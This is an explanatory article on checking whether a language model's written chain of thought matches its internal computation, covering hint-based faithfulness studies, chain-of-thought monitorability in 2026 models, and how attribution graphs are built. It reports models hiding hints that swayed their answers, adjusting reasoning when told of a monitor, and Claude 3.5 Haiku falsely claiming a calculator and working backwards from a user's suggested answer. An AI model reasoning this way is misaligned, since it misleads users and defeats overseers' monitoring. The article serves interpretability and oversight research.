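# Using attribution graphs to check whether a language model's stated reasoning is its actual reasoning

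## Why a model's written reasoning needs checking

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write out their reasoning before or alongside an answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. People read it to judge whether to trust an answer, and AI developers run automated monitors over it to catch misbehaviour. Both uses assume that the text describes how the model reached its answer, but it may not. Training rewards plausible text and good answers, and a model can produce both without accurately describing its own working. Since March 2025, researchers have checked individual cases with attribution graphs, which map the internal steps behind a single piece of output.

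### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it calculates the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again. Each calculation is called a forward pass, so a 500-token chain of thought takes about 500 forward passes.

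Nearly all current models are transformers, a design in which the model first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand) and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at a position and leaves the rest of it in place. The running total is the residual stream. Writing x for the vector at one position, and leaving out some rescaling, a typical block of the stack does two things:

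x ← x + attention(x, vectors at earlier positions)

x ← x + MLP(x)

Attention layers move information between positions. In "Anna lent Tom her bike because she", an attention layer can bring information about Anna to the position of "she". The layer computes a set of weights, called the attention pattern, that determines how much to take from each earlier position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time and consists of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, applies a simple non-linear rule to it, and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the residual stream.

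After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. If z_i is the logit of token i, its probability is e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens j. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as likely. In practice, explaining why a model wrote a certain word means finding what raised that word's logit above the others.

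Attention at a later position uses the internal vectors at earlier positions. These vectors hold more information than the identity of the token at their position, so information can pass from one step of a chain of thought to the next without appearing in the text.

Reading the vectors directly is hard because a single neuron rarely represents a single concept. In a small model that Anthropic researchers analyzed in 2023, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents far more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons. This is possible because a space of n dimensions can fit only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Concepts that are active together interfere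 slightly, but any one passage involves only a few. A feature is a direction of this kind that is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a concept a person can name. Attribution graphs use features rather than neurons as their main units.

### What it means for reasoning to be unfaithful

A chain of thought is unfaithful when it does not reflect the computation that produced the answer. The idea goes back to a definition by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes that definition in one of its prompts, along with a warning against writing something that does not represent the true reasoning or leaving out something that was causally important for the answer. Faithfulness is separate from correctness. If a model makes an arithmetic error, writes it down and gets the wrong answer because of it, its chain of thought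 is faithful. Even a correct proof may be unfaithful if the model would have given the same answer whatever the proof contained.

For an investigator it is worth splitting the failures a little further, into three.

A model's written reasoning can leave out something that influenced its answer. For example, if a user says the answer to a chemistry question is probably C, the model may change its answer to C but write reasoning that discusses only the chemistry.

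A model can write out a calculation it didn't perform. For example, it may give the result of a multiplication when nothing in the forward pass carried out that multiplication, and the number came from a guess or a quite different method.

A model can also produce its steps by working backwards from an answer fixed in advance, computing the intermediate value that will lead to that answer. The best-known example from attribution graphs is a cosine problem for which the user suggested an answer.

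The cases overlap but need different tests. They overlap because a model that works backwards from a user's suggestion will usually also leave the suggestion out of its account. A researcher can detect an omitted influence by removing it and checking whether the answer changes. But an invented calculation may involve no outside influence to remove, and reasoning that runs backwards can look sound line by line.

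### Evidence from behaviour

Most of the behavioural evidence concerns what models leave out of their stated reasoning, and most of it comes from one experimental design. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one option. If the model switches to that option when given the hint, the researcher checks whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. The faithfulness score is the share of switched answers where it does.

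In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), one of the hints was a black square. The prompt opened with several easy questions, each with a black square next to the correct choice, and ended with a question from MMLU, a standard exam-style test, where the square could be next to a wrong choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned the square in 3% of cases, the highest rate among models without special training in long reasoning. The reasoning models, which have that training, mentioned it more often, at 17% for the Qwen model, 25% for DeepSeek's and 35% for Gemini.

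Anthropic's own study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Chen and colleagues, followed in April 2025. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas*, a 2026 report in the Brazilian magazine Exame. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for picking wrong answers that followed the hints. The chains of thought often omitted this shortcut and also argued for the wrong answer with false reasons that had little to do with the choice.

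These percentages are less reliable than their precision suggests. *Lie to Me* (2026), a larger hint study, scored its chains of thought with two classifiers. A Claude Sonnet model acting as judge rated 69.7% of them faithful, while a pipeline that combined keyword patterns with another model rated 82.6% faithful. Most of the disagreement came from two kinds of hint, with gaps of 43 percentage points for sycophancy hints (the user favours an answer) and 33 points for consistency hints. The study's score for DeepSeek R1 was 74.8%, nearly double the 39% in Anthropic's study, which used different questions, hints and scoring. Given these differences, a single rate for how faithful a model is isn't reliable, but the finding that hints often change answers without being mentioned still holds.

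The scoring rule itself is also open to objection. According to Exame, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed at the ACL conference in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations rejected under the hint-mention rule counted as faithful by other measures. On this view, a chain of thought that omits the hint may still describe the steps that led to the answer, which would make it incomplete rather than fabricated. The hint test alone cannot distinguish between the two.

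A model's answer can also omit information that appears in its chain of thought. In *Lie to Me*, GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its thinking traces and in none of its answers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 97.8% of traces and 5.3% of answers. Qwen3.5-27B was much more consistent, at 99.3% and 79.9%. These rates come from keyword matching, so they are only a rough guide to the size of the gap. Still, a user who reads only the final answer will often miss an acknowledgement that a monitor reading the chain of thought would see.

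*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions, without planted hints. The researchers asked a model whether X is larger than Y, and separately whether Y is larger than X. A model sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, and wrote a coherent-looking argument each time. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful when such contradictions followed a systematic lean towards one answer. In the revised version of the paper, the rates were 13% for GPT-4o-mini, 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The low rates for the last two, which are reasoning models, are encouraging, but the test only catches reasoning that leads to a contradiction, so it would miss an invented calculation that gave a consistent answer.

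### Written reasoning in the models of 2026

More recent models have not resolved the doubts about written reasoning. OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. Monitorability is the extent to which a monitoring system can detect misbehaviour, so it is narrower and more practical than faithfulness. A chain of thought could omit much of a model's reasoning and still contain enough for a monitor to detect that the model is deleting the wrong files.

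The decrease has several causes. With written reasoning switched off, Astra can do many more tasks than its predecessors, including ones that require an immediate numerical answer and leave no room for working in the output. The argument that hard problems force a model to show its work applies only to problems the model cannot solve inside its forward passes, and there are now fewer of those. Astra is also better at controlling the content of its chain of thought, and in one evaluation, telling it about a monitor led it to shorten its reasoning disproportionately. OpenAI does not plan to offer users the setting without written reasoning.

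According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests in which researchers instructed it to do so. OpenAI found no sign of hidden reasoning encoded in ordinary-looking text. It also found Astra less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. The *Safety overview* still concludes that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

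A persuasive chain of thought can make a monitor worse at catching violations. Exame reports a simulated security test by the UK AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions for violations. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor an explanation, so the result may not carry over to other settings. Research presented at the ICML conference also found situations where the chain of thought helped monitors catch problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

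### What behavioural tests leave open

A hint experiment establishes that the hint changed the answer, but not how. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes some possibilities: the hint may induce illogical reasoning that the model would otherwise have recognised as flawed, or it may act as a slight, almost unstated bias that builds up over many sentences. It may act early, when the model frames the question, or late, when the model combines the evidence. The paper distinguishes these possibilities by resampling, which means stopping a chain of thought at a chosen sentence, letting the model continue from there many times and counting the answers. Resampling can show at which sentence the hint took effect, but not what happened in the forward passes that produced that sentence.

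Suppose a user suggests the answer 4 to an arithmetic problem, and the model writes three lines of working that end in 4. The model may have done the working honestly, with the suggestion only tipping a close decision at the end. Or it may have started from the 4, divided by whatever the last line required, and written the quotient as though it came from the problem. The text could be identical in both cases, and so could how often the answer changes when the suggestion is removed. Asking the model which it did produces more text that could also be the same in both cases. Outside the laboratory, there is usually no planted hint, so nobody knows which part of the prompt to remove.

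An attribution graph is one attempt to fill this gap. It uses a simplified stand-in for the model to estimate which features were active on one prompt, and how strongly each contributed to the others and to the logit of one output token. In the arithmetic example, an investigator would trace back from the number in the middle of the working to see whether its main inputs came from the problem or from the user's 4.

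## How an attribution graph is built

Researchers first train a transcoder, a second network that imitates the language model's MLP layers using features. This takes most of the effort, but they only do it once for each model. They can then compute a graph for any prompt. The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the features active at each position, the most likely output tokens, and whatever the transcoder failed to imitate. The number on each edge is how much one node contributed directly to another.

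### Where the transcoder came from

MLP layers are the main obstacle to following a computation through a transformer, because they have many non-linear neurons that rarely represent a single concept. By 2024 researchers had a standard tool for finding features, the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a vector inside the model as a sum of a few features. It could list the features present before and after an MLP layer, but explaining how the earlier features produced the later ones still meant working through all the neurons in between.

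In 2024 Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed an alternative to analyzing neurons. Their transcoder receives the same input as an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output using a much wider set of units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. The paper credits two earlier groups with proposing the idea, which neither had explored. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. To check whether the features made sense, they shuffled 50 transcoder features with 50 from a sparse autoencoder and, without knowing which was which, looked for a pattern in the texts that activated each one. They found a clear pattern for 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the others, so the transcoder's features were at least as easy to interpret.

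They also derived a simple formula for how much one feature contributes to a later one, and traced computations backwards by keeping the largest contributions at each step. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) developed this method into the attribution graph. They let features write to several layers, added nodes for the transcoder's errors, and pruned the graph as a whole rather than path by path.

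### Training the transcoder

A transcoder learns two sorts of vector for each feature. An encoder vector determines how strongly the feature responds to an input, and a decoder vector is what the feature adds to the output when it is active. Write x_ℓ for the input to the MLP in layer ℓ at one position, and y_ℓ for the output the MLP really produces. The feature activations are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

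where each row of the matrix E_ℓ is one feature's encoder vector. Multiplying a row by x_ℓ gives a single number, the feature's pre-activation. JumpReLU leaves that number unchanged if it is above a threshold, which the transcoder learns separately for each feature, and otherwise sets it to zero.

A per-layer transcoder (PLT) reconstructs the MLP's output from the features of the same layer. With D_ℓ for the matrix of decoder vectors, the reconstruction is

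ŷ_ℓ = D_ℓ a_ℓ

In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature has a separate decoder vector for its own layer and for every later one. The reconstruction therefore adds up contributions from all layers so far:

ŷ_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ) a_1 + D_(2→ℓ) a_2 + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

Training adjusts the encoders and decoders on a large body of text while the language model itself stays unchanged. The quantity to minimise has two parts:

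loss = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i tanh(c ‖d_i‖ a_i)

The left-hand sum is the reconstruction error over all layers. The right-hand sum, over every feature i, is a penalty for having many active features. The tanh function starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly equals the number of active features, scaled by λ. Multiplying each activation by ‖d_i‖, the length of the feature's decoder vectors taken together, prevents the transcoder from reducing the penalty by making activations tiny and decoder vectors huge. The constant λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy, and c controls how sharply the penalty rises.

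Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer research model. Their largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token, and its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. A CLT for Haiku with 30 million features, 235 of them active per token, had an error of 21.7%. So even a very large transcoder fails to capture a noticeable part of what the MLP layers do.

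The missing part is larger in some layers than in others. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. When they allowed every layer the same number of active features, the CLT left about 5 to 12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. This is a problem for studying reasoning, because the more abstract features tend to be in the middle layers.

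They replaced JumpReLU with a rule that keeps the 360 highest-scoring features across all layers for each token, so that hard layers can have a larger share. This left 27.1% of the variance unexplained, compared with 32.2% for a JumpReLU version that used 452 features. The JumpReLU version also wasted much of its capacity, because 41.2% of its features were inactive for the 250 training steps before the count, compared with 3.2% under the new rule. However, the JumpReLU version used a different sparsity penalty from the tanh penalty above, so the comparison doesn't show how Anthropic's original recipe would have performed.

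CLTs take a lot of compute to train because the number of decoder vectors grows with the number of later layers. A CLT has roughly L/2 times as many decoder parameters as a PLT with the same number of features, where L is the number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features, they estimated 3,844 hours. A university group can train a smaller CLT. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained one for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 in 17 hours on eight H100s.

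### Substituting it for the MLP layers

Once the transcoder is trained, researchers can replace the model's MLP layers with the transcoder's reconstructions. In the resulting "replacement model", attention works as it did in the original, but features take the place of the neurons.

The replacement model is only a moderately good copy of the original. Each reconstruction is slightly wrong, so the next layer receives the wrong input, and the errors build up. Ameisen and colleagues tested an 18-layer model on prompts where its most likely next token was correct but had a probability below 80%. The replacement model built with their largest CLT had the same most likely token on 50% of these prompts. An investigator therefore can't rely on the replacement model to explain why the original wrote a particular number.

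So for each prompt the investigator builds a more exact copy, the local replacement model. This takes one run of the original model on the prompt, during which the investigator records three things:

- the attention patterns;
- the normalization denominators, which are the numbers by which the model divides its vectors to keep them at a standard scale;
- the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction, at every layer and position.

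The local replacement model holds the attention patterns and normalization denominators fixed at their recorded values. It also adds each recorded difference back to the reconstruction as a constant, which becomes an error node in the graph. All its activations and logits then equal those of the original model. The construction guarantees this match, but only for this prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

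### Why freezing makes the sums work

Adding back the errors makes the copy exact, while freezing the attention patterns and normalization denominators lets the investigator divide a feature's activation among its causes.

The input to a feature late in the model is the residual stream at its position, which is a sum of vectors: the embedding of the token (the vector the model first assigns to it), everything that earlier features wrote there, the error terms, and whatever attention layers brought in from other positions. An attention head, one of the parallel units inside an attention layer, takes the vector at an earlier position, multiplies it by a fixed matrix, and scales the result by an attention weight. In the original model, that weight depends on the vectors in a complicated way. Once the weight is frozen, the head only multiplies by constants. Freezing normalization similarly turns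 it into division by a known number.

Every route from an earlier node to the later feature is now linear, so doubling the earlier node would double its contribution and leave the route itself unchanged. The later feature's input is the sum of the contributions from all earlier nodes. Its encoder takes a dot product with that sum, which equals the sum of the dot products with each contribution. The feature's pre-activation is therefore the sum of its incoming edges, plus a constant if the transcoder includes bias terms, as some do. If the pre-activation clears the JumpReLU threshold, the feature's activation equals it.

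The MLP layers would invalidate this argument, since their neurons are non-linear and lie between any two layers. The method needs transcoders in particular because a transcoder feature spans an MLP layer from input to output, so no neurons remain between one feature and the next. The only non-linear step left is each feature's threshold.

Freezing has a price, in that the graph shows what information attention moved but not why attention looked where it did.

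### Computing the edges

The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

edge(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation on this prompt and w(s→t) is the effective linear weight between them, the amount by which the target's pre-activation would rise for each unit of source activation. For a CLT,

w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ d_s(ℓ)ᵀ J_ℓ e_t

Here d_s(ℓ) is the vector that the source writes at layer ℓ, e_t is the target's encoder vector, and the sum covers all layers from the source's own up to the one before the target. The matrix J_ℓ combines every frozen route from the source's output at layer ℓ to the target's input. A route can stay at one position in the residual stream or move to a later position through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by the head's matrix and its recorded attention weight.

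If we ignore normalization, J_ℓ drops out for two features at the same position with no attention involved. With a per-layer transcoder, the weight is then the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector, a formula derived by Dunefsky and colleagues. This dot product is the same for every prompt, and only the source's activation a_s varies. A large edge can therefore mean a strong connection, a very active source, or both.

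Tokens and error nodes have no encoder, so no edges lead into them. Edges out of them use the token's embedding or the recorded error vector in place of the source's activation times its decoder vector. Edges into an output token use the vector the model uses to compute that token's logit in place of the encoder vector. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), which studies whether Qwen models plan words in advance, first subtracts the average of these vectors over the vocabulary. An edge into an output token then measures how much a node raised that token's logit relative to the average token's. This makes sense because only differences between logits affect the probabilities.

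The software finds all the edges into a target with a single backward pass (the procedure that computes gradients when a model is trained). It starts with the output tokens as targets, then repeats the calculation for each active feature. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library for building these graphs, which by default uses the ten most likely output tokens, or fewer if those already cover 95% of the probability. With around a hundred features active at each position, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

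### Indirect influence

An edge represents only the direct effect of one node on another. A number in the prompt may affect the output mainly through a chain of features, so the investigator has to add up its effects along all paths to compare its importance with that of other nodes.

This takes a rescaled version of the graph. First the software replaces every edge weight by its absolute value. Then it divides the edges into each node by their total, so that they become shares adding up to 1. Let A be the table of these shares, with the entry in row t and column s giving the share of t's input that comes directly from s. Multiplying A by itself gives the two-step influences, multiplying again gives the three-step ones, and so on. The indirect influence matrix is the sum of them all:

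B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^-1 − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series comes to an end because edges only run forwards through the model, so no path can go round in a circle. Each entry of B is the combined strength of every path between two nodes, and the strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The direct edges are included, in spite of the name.

Taking absolute values removes the sign of each edge, so a feature that strongly suppressed the output can have as much influence as one that promoted it. An investigator has to return to the original edges to see the direction of the effect.

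### A small example

In this invented example, a user has suggested that the answer to a problem is 4. The last step of the problem multiplies by 5, and the model is about to write 0.8 as an intermediate value. The graph contains one feature, "4/5 gives 0.8", which receives 1.2 from the token "4", 0.5 from the token "5" and 0.3 from an error node, so its activation is 2.0. The effective weight from this feature to the output is 0.7, so the edge between them has a value of 2.0 × 0.7 = 1.4. The output also receives 0.2 directly from "4" and 0.4 from another error node.

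| Receiving node | From "4" | From "5" | From the feature | From error nodes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature "4/5 gives 0.8" | 1.2 | 0.5 | – | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| as shares | 0.60 | 0.25 | – | 0.15 | 1 |
| Output "0.8" | 0.2 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| as shares | 0.10 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1 |

No path here is longer than two steps, so B is simply A + A². The total influence of each source on the output is:

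- for "4", 0.10 directly and 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 through the feature, which makes 0.52;
- for "5", 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.175, all of it through the feature;
- for the error nodes, 0.20 directly and 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.105 through the feature, which makes 0.305.

These add up to 1, since all influence starts at either a token or an error node. Just over half comes from the user's suggestion, as one would expect if the model had worked backwards from the 4. An investigator cannot trace the 0.305 from error nodes any further back.

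### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph runs through error nodes. Both range from 0 to 1, and a higher score is better because it means less of the graph runs through them.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt tokens without passing through an error node. In the example, it is 0.52 + 0.175 = 0.695.

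The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from something other than error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. The output itself has a weight of 1. In the example, the feature gets 0.85 of its input from tokens and has an influence of 0.70. The output gets 0.80 of its input from the feature and "4" combined. The completeness score is therefore (0.70 × 0.85 + 1 × 0.80) / 1.70, or about 0.82.

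Completeness is usually the higher of the two scores because it gives partial credit. If a path starts at an error node and then runs through five well-explained steps, those steps count toward completeness, but the path adds nothing to the replacement score. The replacement score is often more relevant for checking a chain of thought, because the investigator must trace a number in the working back to the prompt to find out whether it came from the problem or from the user.

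Neither score measures whether a person can understand the graph. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) shows this with graphs that use the model's own neurons as nodes. A graph that includes every neuron has no reconstruction error, so it gets a perfect replacement score of 1.0, even though transcoders were meant to save readers from having to interpret neurons. Having more active features can also raise the score. In the comparison by Zhuo and colleagues, the JumpReLU version reconstructed the MLP layers least accurately but had the second-highest replacement score, which they attribute to its larger number of active features.

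Comparing scores between papers is also risky. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of around 0.8 and completeness of around 0.95 on GPT-2 and the small Llama model, while the best CLT in *Cross-Layer TopK* reached 0.617 and 0.902 on the larger Qwen model. The models and transcoder sizes differ, and Zhuo and colleagues excluded prompts with an easy next token. Sometimes the definitions differ too. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the website Neuronpedia computes scores with the same names for the part of the graph that a user has selected, and counts only features the user has put into groups, so a low score there may just mean that the user hasn't finished grouping.

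### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders compared

Ameisen and colleagues built graphs for the 18-layer model with both sorts of transcoder, each with 10 million features in total.

| | CLT | PLT |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length from tokens to output | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The two kinds of graph have almost equal completeness scores, so they lose about the same share of influence to error nodes at each step. Their replacement scores differ greatly because a PLT graph has more steps at which influence is lost. A rough calculation nearly reproduces the replacement scores. If each step keeps a share of the influence equal to the completeness score, about 0.60 (0.80^2.3) remains after 2.3 steps, and about 0.40 (0.78^3.7) remains after the PLT graph's 3.7 steps.

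PLT paths are longer partly because models write the same information at several layers. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and since normalization divides by its size, older information fades unless later layers write it again. A PLT needs a new feature each time, while a single CLT feature can write to all of those layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contained a path of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. The CLT graph reduced them to features in layer 1. Shorter paths also lower the risk that one missing feature will prevent the investigator from tracing a path back to the prompt.

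But this merging can hide real steps. In the PLT graph for the same prompt, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and then features for the city and the country strengthened each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this. Only an experiment on the original model can show whether it takes these steps. If it does, the CLT graph oversimplifies the computation.

Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs trained with the same amount of compute as PLTs did better on some measures and about as well on others. PLTs are easier to train, and much of the work on open models relies on them. Hanna and Ameisen, for example, used PLTs with 163,840 features per layer to study Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters. Results from the 18-layer model suggest that readers will fail to trace a path more often in a PLT graph than in a CLT graph, but nobody has shown that the difference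 is as large in other models.

### Pruning, and what it costs

A full graph is too large to read, so the last step is to remove the nodes and edges that matter least. The software ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones until they account for a set share of the total influence, 80% by default. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target node's influence, and keeps the top edges in the same way, up to 98% by default. These defaults typically leave about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) instead keeps 95% of the edge influence.

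Ameisen and colleagues measured the loss on a prompt in which the model completes the acronym of an invented organisation, the International Advanced Security Group. They recalculated the completeness score, counting every removed node as an error.

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
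| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The default setting leaves 55 nodes, few enough for a person to work through in one sitting. The completeness score of 0.70 means that 30% of the input to those nodes, weighted by their influence, now comes from error nodes or from features no longer shown. The 0.95 setting recovers more than half of that loss but leaves over four times as many nodes. Ameisen and colleagues chose their thresholds by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph readable, and they describe the thresholds as arbitrary.

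The pruning setting matters most when a graph seems to show that the model's stated reasoning is faithful. Pruning ranks nodes one by one, so it can remove the many weak features through which a hint acts, even if their combined effect is large. If the default graph shows no path from the user's suggestion to a step in the working, the investigator should check a setting such as 0.95 before taking this as a sign that the suggestion had no effect.

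## The suggested-answer case and other mismatches between explanation and computation

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines three short pieces of written reasoning by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In the first, the model takes a square root, and the attribution graph shows the same calculation as the text. In the second, the model claims to have used a calculator to find a cosine, but the graph shows no sign of a calculation. In the third, the user suggests an answer to a problem involving the same cosine, and the model works backwards from that answer. The paper also examines the sum 36 + 59, which the model gets right, though it wrongly describes how it found the answer.

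All of these graphs rely on a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, which still fails to capture a fair part of the model's computation.

### A square root the model can calculate

The first problem requires the square root of 0.64. A person might take the square root of 64, which is 8, and move the decimal point to get 0.8. The attribution graph shows the model doing something similar, with features for the square root of 64 leading to the answer, so Lindsey and colleagues count this chain of thought as faithful.

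The model may have memorised the square root of 64, as many people have, so "calculate" may be too strong a word here. That wouldn't make the chain of thought unfaithful, because the text only presents 0.8 as the square root of 0.64, and the graph supports that account of where the number came from.

The square root case also serves as a control for the two cosine cases. If the graph had shown no recognisable calculation even for this easy problem, its absence in a harder problem would be very weak evidence that the model didn't do the calculation.

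### A cosine it cannot calculate

The second problem requires cos(23423). Cosines repeat every 2π, or about 6.283, so a person working in radians would first subtract 3,727 full turns from 23,423. That leaves 5.568, whose cosine is about 0.755. The subtraction needs an accurate value of π, because using 3.14 would introduce an error of almost 12 radians, nearly two full turns, and make the result meaningless. Claude 3.5 Haiku can't do this calculation, at least not directly.

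The model nevertheless produces an answer and claims to have used a calculator. Even without a graph, we know this claim is false, because the model had no access to a calculator. But it could still have worked out the number in some other way, and a graph can help to check that. Lindsey and colleagues found no evidence of a real calculation and concluded that the model was apparently guessing. They call this "bullshitting", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for making claims without caring whether they are true.

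They also warn that the model may have done some computation that their method can't detect. For example, it may have learned which values cosines tend to take. If an angle is equally likely to lie anywhere on the circle, its cosine is above 0.9 or below −0.9 about 29% of the time, and between −0.1 and 0.1 only about 6% of the time. A model that had learned this could make a better guess by putting a 9 after the decimal point, but it still wouldn't be using the number 23,423.

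The evidence that the model invented its cosine answer is weaker than the evidence that its square-root reasoning was faithful. In the square-root case, the researchers found a path through the graph and identified its features. In the cosine case, they looked for a path and didn't find one, but their method misses some of the model's activity. The result is consistent with either a pure guess or a calculation spread over features that the transcoder failed to learn.

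### The same cosine with a suggested answer

The third case also involves cos(23423), but the user says they worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model writes 0.8 as an intermediate value, then multiplies it by 5 to get 4. This looks like an ordinary calculation that happens to confirm the user's result.

The model's text multiplies 0.8 by 5 to get 4, but in the attribution graph the model gets 0.8 by dividing 4 by 5. Lindsey and colleagues traced the causes of this intermediate value and found groups of features that they labelled "4", "5", "divide by 5", "4 / 5 → 0.8" and "say 8", connected roughly in that order. The "4" comes from the user's suggestion, and the "5" comes partly from the problem and partly from the model's own phrase about multiplying by 5.

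The working contains an error, because five times the cosine of 23,423 is not 4. In radians, the cosine is about 0.755, and five times that is about 3.78. In degrees, 23,423 is 65 full turns plus 23 degrees, so the cosine is about 0.921 and the product is about 4.60. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, therefore describes the user's hint as incorrect.

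But the arithmetic alone doesn't prove that the model worked backwards. Someone who calculated the cosine correctly and rounded it to one decimal place would also write 0.8, then multiply by 5 to get 4. That would be careless forward reasoning, since the rounding changes the result by about 0.22. Someone who solved the square-root problem honestly would also write 0.8, which is the exact answer there. The digits therefore can't show which process produced them, so evidence of backward reasoning has to come from the graph and from experiments.

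Dividing the user's answer by 5 is a reasonable way to estimate the cosine. If the user is reliable and really did get 4, the cosine must be close to 0.8, so this estimate is usually better than a random guess. The model could have written that it couldn't calculate the cosine, but that the user's answer implied a value of about 0.8. That chain of thought would have been faithful, and the user would have known that it offered no independent check. The actual text is unfaithful because it presents a number derived from the user's answer as a step towards that answer.

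### Testing the backward reading

An attribution graph describes a stand-in for the model, so Lindsey and colleagues also ran experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. After labeling and grouping the graph's features, they inhibited groups of them and measured the effect on the other features and the output. In a separate test, they changed the user's suggested answer in both the cosine and square-root problems.

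| Change | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit "say 8" or "4 / 5 → 0.8" | Responses beginning with "8" become less likely | These features helped to produce the intermediate value |
| Inhibit "4", "5" or "divide by 5" | The response moves away from 0.8 | The intermediate value depends on a 4 and on a division by 5 |
| Suggest a different answer to the cosine problem | The chain of thought ends at the new answer | The written reasoning follows the user's suggestion |
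| Suggest a different answer to the square-root problem | The model still finds that the square root of 64 is 8 and gives the correct answer | A suggestion alone isn't enough to determine the model's answer |

Inhibiting any group also reduced the activity of the groups further along the path, as the graph predicted. The paper gives more weight to changes in the output, because its method of intervention makes some of the agreement between features automatic.

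The inhibition experiments support the claim about mechanism by showing that features for 4, 5 and division by 5 influenced the number in the middle of the working. That is hard to reconcile with a model that calculated the cosine and rounded it. By themselves, the experiments don't show that the 4 came from the user. The number 23423 also contains a 4, so inhibiting "4" features may suppress more than the user's suggestion. The graph traces the 4 to the suggestion, but it describes the stand-in, so that link has to be tested separately in the model itself.

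Changing the suggested answer provides that check. The number 23423 stays the same, so any change in the chain of thought must be due to the suggestion. A model that had really calculated the cosine should get the same result whether the user suggested 3 or 4. This test is purely behavioural, so a researcher could run it without building a graph.

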